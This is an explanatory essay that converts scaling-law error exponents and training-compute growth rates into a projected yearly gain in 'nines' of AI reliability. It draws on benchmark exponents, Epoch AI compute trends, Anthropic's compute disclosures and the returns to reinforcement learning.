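# Nines of AI reliability per year: projecting from compute growth and its slowdown

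## Nines, compute and the formula that links them

An AI system's reliability is the share of its tasks that it completes correctly. Developers raise it partly by training larger models on more data, which takes more computation. Researchers have found that errors tend to fall along a smooth curve as computation grows, and developers have multiplied that computation by a fairly steady factor each year. As long as both trends continue, reliability should improve by a fixed amount each year. The size of this yearly gain matters because many uses of AI become practical only when failures are rare. The gain may not last, because limits on electricity, chips, capital and construction time may slow the growth of computation around 2030.

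### Counting reliability in nines

Engineers state success rates close to 100% in "nines". A system that succeeds on 90% of its tasks has one nine of reliability, 99% makes two and 99.9% three, so each further nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. In symbols,

nines = −log10(error rate)

where the error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks attempted. The formula also covers values between the whole numbers: a success rate of 50% is 0.3 nines, 80% is 0.7 and 95% is 1.3.

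| Nines | Success rate | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.1 (one in 100,000) |

Percentages make these differences hard to see. Nielsen (2026), in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?*, compares uptime percentages to earthquake magnitudes, where a small change in the number means a large change in the earthquake's strength. His example is a software service that was up 98.31% of the time. That would be a top grade at school, but it meant 12 hours of trouble in 30 days.

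Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, prefers to measure reliability by the share of requests that succeed rather than by uptime, the older measure, since a service spread over the whole world is nearly always up somewhere. At four nines, a service with 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. The same measure also works for AI systems, with tasks in place of requests. Tasks, like requests, differ in importance; the chapter notes that a failed sign-up does more harm than a failed check for new mail. Tasks also differ in difficulty. The same model may have three nines on simple arithmetic and half a nine on legal research, so a pace, meaning nines gained per calendar year, makes sense only on a fixed set of tasks.

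The later nines are valuable in long chains of steps. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing for VentureBeat, calculated success rates for a ten-step workflow that fails if any step fails. At 90% reliability per step, the workflow succeeds 35% of the time; at 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time; and at 99.9%, it succeeds 99% of the time. The workflow therefore has about one nine fewer than its individual steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, calculates that a 100-step chain at 99% per step has a 36.6% chance of success. It also gives a formula for how many steps a system can run before a person has to check it. For a 90% chance of no failures between checks, the limit is 10 steps at two nines and 105 at three. Both calculations treat failures as independent, which is rarely quite true. Mungel warns that shared faults, such as a login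 service going down, will dominate unless engineers harden the shared services.

### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a count of work done, and a slow chip running for a year can do as much of it as a fast chip running for a month. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual rule of thumb:

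training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before it, which is a little over 1.8 orders of magnitude. Growth of 5x a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, because log10(5) is 0.70.

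### The power law and the pace

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its compute. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, they take the form of power laws and have held across many orders of magnitude. Applied to the error rate, such a law reads

error = a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, a is a constant that depends on the tasks and the training method, and α is the error exponent, which sets how quickly errors fall. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the left side into nines:

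nines = α × log10(C) − log10(a)

The formula is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds α nines, regardless of the model's starting point.

The left side rises by one when log10(C) rises by 1/α, so each additional nine requires 10^(1/α) times as much compute.

The pace comes from letting compute grow. If C rises by a factor g each year, log10(C) rises by log10(g) each year, and

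pace = α × log10(g)

If α is 0.25 and g is 5, each additional nine takes 10^4, or 10,000, times as much compute. Reliability then improves by 0.25 × log₁₀ 5, or about 0.175 nines a year, which is one nine every 5.7 years. A developer starting from a training run the size of GPT-4's would need 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the next nine and 2 × 10^33 for the one after that.

The pace does not depend on the constant a, so a model at one nine and a model at three gain nines at the same speed if they share an exponent. The pace is proportional to the exponent α, and the compute needed for each additional nine is even more sensitive to it. An exponent of 0.5 lowers that requirement to 100x, while 0.125 raises it to 100 million x. The pace depends on the growth factor g only through its logarithm. Doubling g from 5 to 10 raises the pace from 0.175 to 0.25, and g would have to fall from 5 to 2.2 to halve the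 pace. An error in the exponent therefore changes the projection more than an error of the same proportion in the growth factor.

Better algorithms fit into the same formula because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, which has the same effect as adding compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. *The Scaling Paradox* quotes an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold and the pace in the example would rise to 0.29 nines a year. Forethought's essay adds that such improvements lower the constant in front of the power law but don't change the exponent, which would mean that each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds the same number of nines.

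*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) arrives at the power law from a different starting point. It models performance as P = A/(1 + A), where A is the level of the underlying technology, so the error rate, 1 − P, is 1/(1 + A). When A is large, this is very nearly 1/A, so if A grows as a power of compute, errors fall as the same power. The approximation is about 11% off at 90% success and about 1% off at 99%. The model also helps reconcile the power law with studies of AI benchmarks, which often find that accuracy follows an S-curve against orders of magnitude of compute, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. At high reliability, an S-curve of this kind is approximately a power law in errors.

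### The march of nines

Most people who talk about nines in AI got the idea from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called that work "a march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. After a flawless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, Karpathy thought the technology was close, but more than a decade later he still considered it unfinished. He recalled, without much confidence, that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in roughly five years. That is 0.4 to 0.6 nines a year, two to three times the pace in the worked example.

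Patel doubted that the history would repeat itself, because much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Putting them to work in a new field might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still have many gaps and software has far more surface area than driving. They disagreed about how fast nines can be added, but neither questioned that each nine takes the same amount of work. The evidence for that rule is thin. *The Novelty Bottleneck* repeats it, but takes it from Karpathy. Jason Gorman, whom Nielsen quotes, applied it to coding agents in August 2026.

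Google's chapter gives a contrary rule of thumb, that an incremental improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. If each increment is a nine and cost is a proxy for compute, this is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The match is loose because the chapter's costs are for spare machines and engineers' time. Still, the comparison shows that "the same amount" is vague. Under the power law, each nine multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so the absolute amounts are very unequal. In the worked example, the second nine needs 10,000 times as much compute as the first.

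When compute grows fivefold every year, each 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, so nines arrive at a steady rate. They would also arrive at a steady rate with no growth in inputs if a team of constant size worked on them and every nine took the same amount of work. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from the trend alone. If compute stopped growing, the steady rate would continue only in the second case.

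If a developer's compute grows fivefold in the first year and then rises by the same absolute amount each year, the first year adds 0.175 nines at α = 0.25, the same as under exponential growth. After ten years, compute is 41 times its starting level and the total gain is 0.40 nines, compared with 1.75 under exponential growth. The next ten years add 0.07 nines, and gaining a full nine would take about 2,500 years from the start.

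Lu works out a related case in which the yearly energy budget is fixed and only efficiency can improve. After ten years, accumulated compute reaches 11 times its starting level if efficiency stays constant, and about 90 times if efficiency doubles every two years. Lu assumes the doubling rates, so the derivation cannot show that the doublings will happen. Energy used equals compute divided by efficiency, so a developer who wants 10,000 times the compute needs some mixture of larger power supplies, longer training runs and more operations per joule.

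### What the projection assumes

The pace formula is only algebra. Whether it describes real AI systems depends on four premises.

1. Errors fall as a power of compute all the way up to the reliability in question. The chief threat is an error floor, a part of the error rate that more compute does not remove. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and finds that it levels off near 95%. With a floor of 5%, no amount of compute would get past 1.3 nines. The paper also reports that each tenfold increase in compute buys only one or two percentage points of accuracy, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because gains in percentage points shrink under a perfect power law too. With α at 0.25, ten times the compute takes errors from 10% to 5.6% and later from 1% to 0.56%, which is the same progress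 in nines. The levelling-off is the real worry, and it may belong to the test: a wrong answer in the key counts against every model, however large.

2. The exponent is known, and it is an exponent for task failures. The best-established scaling laws describe loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. *The Scaling Paradox* takes an exponent of about 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 study of loss, so that halving the loss takes a million times the compute. If task errors obeyed the same exponent, a nine would cost a factor of 10^20 and the projection would be of no practical interest. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay of June 2026, argues that nobody yet knows how reliability scales, and that it need not behave like average accuracy.

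3. The growth rate is right, for training compute and for algorithms. Because the formula takes the logarithm, it forgives moderate errors here.

4. The growth persists. This premise can fail while the other three hold. In a February 2026 forum discussion, Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord was neutral on whether the scaling laws for loss would continue to hold and doubted the inputs instead: the gains come from exponentially increasing resources, and "these can't continue forever". Ord allowed that new ways of using compute might take over as old ones run out, each with its own S-curve stacked on the last, but expected the push from scaling to be about half as important as it had been since 2020.

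## Which error exponent to use, and whether the law holds at high reliability

The pace depends more on the error exponent α than on any other input. The table shows the pace for five values of α, assuming training compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms don't change.

| α | Compute for one more nine | Nines per year | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10^20 times | 0.035 | 29 |
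| 0.1 | 10^10 times | 0.07 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 0.175 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.70 | 1.4 |

A model at 90% needs two more nines to reach 99.9%, which takes 57 years in the first row and just under three in the last. Published exponents range from about 0.02 to 0.5, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of error against different inputs.

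### Prediction loss and task failures

The 0.05 in the first row is the prediction-loss exponent from Ord's essay for Forethought. It comes from a chart in which loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, which Ord calls "extreme diminishing returns".

Loss, however, is an average of log probabilities rather than a failure rate. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then averaging over the text. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%, so halving the loss in this example makes the actual next token about 20 times as probable.

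Much of the loss also cannot be removed. Many different words could reasonably follow "She walked into the", and no model can know which one the writer chose. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote a formula that Microsoft AI fitted to its own models in 2026:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10^22)^(−0.177)

The 0.696 remains however large C becomes. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the total loss falls by only 12%, from 0.885 to 0.780, while the removable part falls by 56%. Fitting an exponent to the total loss over that range would give about 0.03, whereas the removable part has an exponent of 0.177. A constant floor under the loss would also make the curve of loss against compute bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. This may explain the bend in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling.

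Success on a task may also depend on very few tokens. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token document determines whether the answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 90% to 99%. The failure rate falls tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, but the average loss over the document falls by only about 0.0001.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark accuracy against loss and found a close match. On the steep part of such a curve, a small fall in loss goes with a large rise in accuracy. But when they forecast the accuracy of larger models by predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, the forecasts were off by 6.4% on average. Predicting accuracy directly from compute cut this to 2.0%. They attributed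 the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second. For projecting reliability, an exponent fitted directly to task accuracy is therefore preferable to one that starts from loss.

### Early estimates from images, speech and text

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad survey of such exponents in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on increasingly large subsets of the same data, using about 50 years of processor time in total. Errors fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields they studied. The exponent was 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 for classifying images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. It was between 0.07 and 0.09 for language models, which they scored by loss.

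These exponents relate errors to data, but the pace formula needs an exponent for compute. Training compute grows roughly as model size times the amount of data, and the size of the best image models grew as the 0.57 power of the data. Compute therefore grew as about the 1.57 power of the data, so an exponent of 0.31 for data becomes about 0.20 for compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, reliability gains a nine about every seven years.

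The exponent also depends on what counts as a failure. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent in data of 0.31 when the model's best guess had to be correct, and 0.49 when the right category only had to be among its five best guesses. The models and training images were the same in both cases. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve but barely changed its slope, which agrees with Ord's point that better algorithms change the constant and not the exponent.

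A follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), estimated how much datasets and models would have to grow to reach accuracy targets that experts had set beyond human level. Depending on the application, datasets would have to be 33 to 971 times as large and models 6.6 to 456 times as large. If compute grows as the product of the two, reaching the targets would take somewhere between 200 and 440,000 times as much compute.

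A year later, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) made a much gloomier projection. It drew on 1,058 papers to compare the error rates of published models with the computation behind them. For ImageNet, the computation in a single pass through the network gave an exponent of 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.14. Training compute, estimated from the number of processors, their speed and the running time, gave an exponent of about 0.07. The exponent was 0.13 for question answering, and only about 0.02 for detecting objects in pictures, recognising names in text and translating.

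The best ImageNet model at the time had an error rate of 11.5% and had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Thompson and colleagues projected that an error rate of 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and about $100 billion, and that 1% would take 10^37 FLOP and $10^20. They did not expect anyone to pay for this, so progress would have to come from more efficient methods. They saw room for such methods because theory allows an exponent as high as 0.25.

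GPT-4 was later trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 200 times the ImageNet figure for 2020. That was more than the 10^24 FLOP projected for a 2% error rate in question answering, but only 1/500 of the compute projected for 5% on ImageNet. The largest training runs have been for language models, so nobody has tested the ImageNet projection by training an image classifier with as much compute as GPT-4.

The low exponents also deserve some caution. Thompson and colleagues compared models that different teams had built in different ways, and computation explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Hestness's team varied the scale of a single family of models, which is closer to what the pace formula assumes.

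### Exponents from language-model benchmarks

The most useful exponents for the projection come from Krajewski and colleagues, who relate accuracy on tasks directly to training compute. They trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their law is

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

with a separate A and α for each benchmark. They fitted these on runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average.

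If the error rate is e, the left side of the law is −ln(1 − e), which is very nearly e when e is small. At 90% accuracy the left side is 0.105, against an error rate of 0.1, and at 99% the two differ by only half a percent. At high accuracy the law is therefore approximately error = A / C^α, so α is the error exponent. At lower accuracy errors fall more slowly than α suggests, and at 50% the effective exponent is about 69% of α.

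On multiple-choice tests, the team first corrected the scores for lucky guesses. The correction multiplies every error rate by the same constant, so it doesn't change the exponent.

The paper's coefficients do not work in the formula as labelled, since they would put α between 7 and 19. They do reproduce the reported accuracies if the column headed "A" holds e^(−α) and the column headed "alpha" holds ln A. The table uses this reading. A second set of fits in the paper, with model size and data as separate inputs, points to similar exponents for most of the benchmarks. The table's last column is an estimate from the absolute and relative errors that the team reports for its larger runs.

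| Benchmark | Task | α | Years per nine at 5x a year | Accuracy of the larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.37 | 3.8 | 58% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 0.29 | 5.0 | 80% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.27 | 5.4 | 93% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.23 | 6.3 | 73% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.21 | 6.9 | 42% |
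| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.19 | 7.7 | 52% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.18 | 7.8 | 78% |
| LAMBADA | Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.18 | 7.9 | 75% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.18 | 8.2 | 33% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.15 | 9.3 | 81% |
| LBPP | Harder programming problems | 0.14 | 10 | 11% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 0.13 | 11 | 23% |

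The median exponent is 0.185, which gives 0.13 nines a year, or one nine every 7.7 years. At that exponent, each nine takes about 250,000 times as much compute. The twelve exponents range from 0.13 to 0.37, which gives 0.09 to 0.26 nines a year. All of them are well above the exponent of 0.05 for loss, and all but three are below the 0.25 used in the worked example, so that example is somewhat optimistic.

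This range is tentative. The models had gone through only the first stage of training, on general text, code and mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences, can change how accuracy scales. The training data also matter. When the team used only web text, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so there was no exponent to fit for those tasks. The growth in the length of tasks that models can complete gives another, less direct estimate of the exponent.

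The exponents also describe a single attempt at each problem. On HumanEval, the team found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate also falls as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. But this pass rate counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so extra attempts improve reliability only where the user can identify a correct one, such as by running the program against tests.

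### Three forms of the law

Formulas that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different projections at high reliability. Thompson and colleagues found that a formula in which compute grows exponentially as errors fall fitted about as well as the power law. For a 1% error rate on ImageNet, the power law gave 10^37 FLOP and the exponential formula gave 10^129. The exponential projections match a rule in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error. If compute grows at a steady rate under such a rule, each nine takes ten times as long as the one before.

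Three other forms matter more for language models, and they lead to different paces.

**A pure power law.** The pace is constant at every level of reliability, as in the first table.

**A power law with an error floor.** The law gains a constant term:

error = floor + a × C^(−α)

The pace at any moment is then

pace = α × log10(g) × (1 − floor / error)

where g is the yearly growth factor of compute. With a floor of 0.5%, reliability can never pass 2.3 nines. At 90% reliability the floor hardly matters, and the pace is 95% of what it would be without one. At 99%, half of the remaining errors belong to the floor and the pace has halved. At 99.4%, it is down to a sixth.

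Hestness and colleagues list several causes of error floors, including wrong labels in the test or training data and inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. They had not yet reached such a floor in any real application, though they did find one in toy problems. Cleaning a test removes its wrong labels, but missing information is a problem with the task itself, so it limits a deployed system as well as a benchmark score.

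Krajewski and colleagues refitted their law with a floor. For seven of the twelve benchmarks, the best fit had no floor. For three, the fitted floor capped accuracy at 90.3% (PIQA), 91.2% (HellaSwag) and 94.7% (LAMBADA), and adding it improved predictions for the larger runs on all three. The LAMBADA figure would cap reliability at 1.3 nines. A fitted ceiling means little until models come close to it, and the team considers the ceilings for the other two benchmarks, 78% and 51%, unlikely to be correct because the models in the fit were still far from a perfect score.

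**A power law in logit accuracy.** Bu and colleagues, a group at Meta, fit a power law to a transformed accuracy:

logit accuracy = ln((accuracy − a) / (1 − accuracy))

Here a is the score a model would get by guessing. Near 100%, each extra nine divides the denominator by ten and barely changes the numerator, so it adds about 2.3 to the logit. At high reliability, a power law in the logit is therefore a power law in the number of nines.

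How the pace changes depends on the sign of the exponent. If it is positive, nines grow as a power of compute. Because compute grows exponentially over time, nines do too, and the pace keeps rising. If the exponent is negative, the logit approaches a fixed limit and the pace falls to zero, as it does with an error floor. A pure power law in errors falls between these cases, with the logit rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. On HellaSwag, the Meta group found that its power law looks much like an S-curve with a ceiling, so a good fit within the range of the data does not show what happens near 100%.

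The next table compares the three forms for a model that starts at 90%, with compute growing fivefold a year. The floor of 0.5% and the logit exponent of 0.1 are illustrations, not estimates.

| Form of the law | Pace | Years from 90% to 99% | Years from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law, α = 0.25 | Constant | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| The same with a 0.5% floor | Falls to zero | 7.3 | Never |
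| Logit accuracy proportional to C^0.1 | Rises | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The three forms are less than three years apart on the first nine. On the second they differ about whether it will ever arrive.

Even without a floor, progress can slow. When Krajewski and colleagues treated model size and data as separate inputs, they got a sum of two power laws, one for each. As both inputs grow, the term that falls faster becomes negligible, and the slower one determines the rate of improvement. On PIQA, the compute exponent would fall from about 0.15 to about 0.10, and each additional nine of reliability would eventually take 15 years instead of 9.

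### How far 99.9% lies beyond the data

The highest accuracies in the Apple study are about 93%, on SciQ, or a little over one nine. Reaching 99.9% would take nearly two more nines. On most of the other benchmarks, the models were still below one nine (90%).

If the fitted law for SciQ holds without an error floor, reaching 99.9% accuracy would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is two million times the compute of the largest model in the study, or nine years of fivefold annual growth. For ARC-Easy, also a set of science questions, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10^35 FLOP and nearly 19 years. GPT-4 used about 500 times as much compute as the study's largest run, so a leading developer would start several years further along. Even so, the ten-year gap between two such similar tests is a fair measure of how uncertain the exponent is.

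The team tested the law over a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which adds only about 0.2 nines at SciQ's exponent. The projection to 99.9% therefore extends the curve by more than eight times the tested distance. Forecasts of loss have spanned larger increases in compute. Bu and colleagues predicted the final loss of a Microsoft model to within 0.3%, using models with about 130 times less compute and three early checkpoints of the large model itself. But that does not help much here, because a precise forecast of loss can still leave the failure rate very uncertain.

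At 93% accuracy, an error floor of 0.5% would account for only one failure in fourteen. The study could not have detected such a floor, because its predictions for SciQ were off by about the same amount, half a percentage point. Researchers would need tests on which models already fail less than once in a hundred attempts, with answer keys that contain fewer mistakes than the models make, to tell a pure power law from one that levels off at 2.3 nines.

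## How fast training compute and algorithms are improving

The other input to the pace formula is g, the yearly growth factor in the number of operations used to train a single model. Published growth rates for AI computing range from about 2.5x to 5x a year, largely because they measure different things. Chip sales, data-centre capacity and company spending are easier to observe, but they may grow faster or slower than g because the share that goes to a single model can change.

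### Growth in training compute

The usual source for g is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Frontier models here are the five with the most training compute at any given time. With α at 0.185, the median exponent from Apple's benchmarks, that interval corresponds to gaining one nine every seven to nine years.

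In 2024, Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5x a year would have reached 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 falls between the two. But the growth rate depends on the starting date. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, because these models began small and had to catch up with the largest systems in other fields.

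Total computing power at the leading companies has grown a little more slowly. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), which is growth of about 4x a year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

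| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, to 2025 | about 4x | 0.60 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | 0.60 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | 0.48 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.40 |
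| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 |

Several rows are consistent with each other. If training costs rise 3.5x a year and chips deliver 1.49x as much compute per dollar each year, training compute would grow 5.2x a year. Multiplying each company's spending growth by the same 1.49x gives compute growth of about 6x for Anthropic and 4.5x for OpenAI. Those two figures are probably too high, because both companies rent most of their chips and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

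The company figures measure g only indirectly, because a company's chips also serve its users and run its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can therefore increase the compute for its largest training run faster than its total compute for a while, by giving that run a larger share. Likewise, frontier training compute can grow faster than worldwide chip sales only while it uses a growing share of the world's chips.

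### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth in compute to more chips, depending on whether the sample includes the top ten models or only the top five, and about a third to longer runs. That leaves roughly a fifth to a quarter for better chips.

| Source of growth | Share of the total | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly factor |
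|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 40–48% | 0.28–0.34 | 1.9–2.2x |
| Longer runs | about 33% | 0.23 | 1.7x |
| Better chips | 19–27% | 0.13–0.19 | 1.4–1.5x |

The shares apply to the logarithm of compute, which is why the factors multiply to 5x instead of adding up to it.

The split is rough. When Epoch AI measured the length of training runs directly, it found growth of only 1.4x a year, which would account for a fifth of the total rather than a third. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead calculates how much compute each model could have used if its chips had run for exactly one year. That quantity grew 3.2x a year while actual training compute grew 4.8x, so longer runs contributed about 1.5x a year. Only 19 of the 42 models in the sample had published or estimated run lengths. Developers may also have become better at keeping their chips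 busy, but Epoch AI left this out because it had data on only 22 models and the gain was small, about 1.1x a year.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer the way clusters can keep getting bigger. If run length stays fixed, compute growth of 3.2x a year and an exponent of 0.185 give 0.09 nines a year instead of 0.13.

### What outsiders know about recent models

Most of the evidence for growth of 5x a year comes from before 2025. The leading companies keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out a little over two years after GPT-4 and used 25 times as much compute, which works out to growth of about 4x a year.

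An average since 2020 also responds slowly to a change in the growth rate. If compute had grown 5x a year until the start of 2025 and 2.5x a year from then until November 2026, the average over the whole period would still be just over 4x, inside Epoch AI's interval.

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The total includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

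If compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-3 onwards, the largest models of mid-2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, some 50 times Kaplan's figure of 10^26. At 4x a year, they would have used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 12 times that figure. Growth from GPT-4 to a 10^26 FLOP model in mid-2026 works out to only 1.6x a year. At that rate, without algorithmic improvements, adding a nine of reliability would take about 25 years.

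That last comparison understates the trend, because it sets one of the largest runs of 2023 against mid-sized models of 2026. It covers only "most" models, so some could be larger. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of frontier training runs, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He also lowered his estimate for the earlier Opus 4 models, which he had put at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thought a quarter of that more likely. His guess for Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, fell from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would mean growth of about 3x a year since GPT-4.

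Claude may also take unusually little compute to train. McCandlish said Anthropic cannot see its rivals' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had already given low figures in early 2025, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though later models would be much bigger.

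Kaplan's statement is therefore compatible with growth of 5x a year for the very largest runs, but it shows that a model can be among the most capable without using as much compute as those runs. For the models people actually use, 3x is a reasonable low case for g and 5x a reasonable high one.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Until 2024, RL used a very small share of training compute. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI used nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

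This complicates the meaning of C in the power law. The exponents from Apple's benchmarks describe pretraining, and an operation used for RL may not reduce errors by the same amount. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) tries to measure the difference using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In these charts, the score on a mathematics contest rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for compute used in answering, so RL would need about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Earlier studies had found that 100 times more pretraining compute gave about the same gain as 1,000 times more compute for answering, so Ord concluded that matching this gain would take about a million times more RL compute.

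If a millionfold increase in RL compute has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the power-law exponent for RL is a third as large. An α of 0.185 for pretraining would then correspond to about 0.06 for RL, and gaining a nine through RL alone would take around 10^16 times as much RL compute.

Even with returns that poor, scaling up RL was an efficient use of compute at first. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Multiplying the RL compute by 100 only doubles the total, and by Ord's estimate it helps as much as 4.6 times as much pretraining would. The next hundredfold increase brings the same gain but multiplies total compute by about 50. Gains made while RL was catching up with pretraining may therefore overstate what later growth will bring.

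The main objection is that RL has improved models more than such returns would suggest. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored only 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses were nearly identical while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

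These comparisons show that RL can add a great deal, but not how much compute it took, so they do not yield an exponent. They also include the effect of better RL methods, whereas Ord's reading holds methods fixed. It relies on a single pair of charts, which cover one mathematics contest and one early model.

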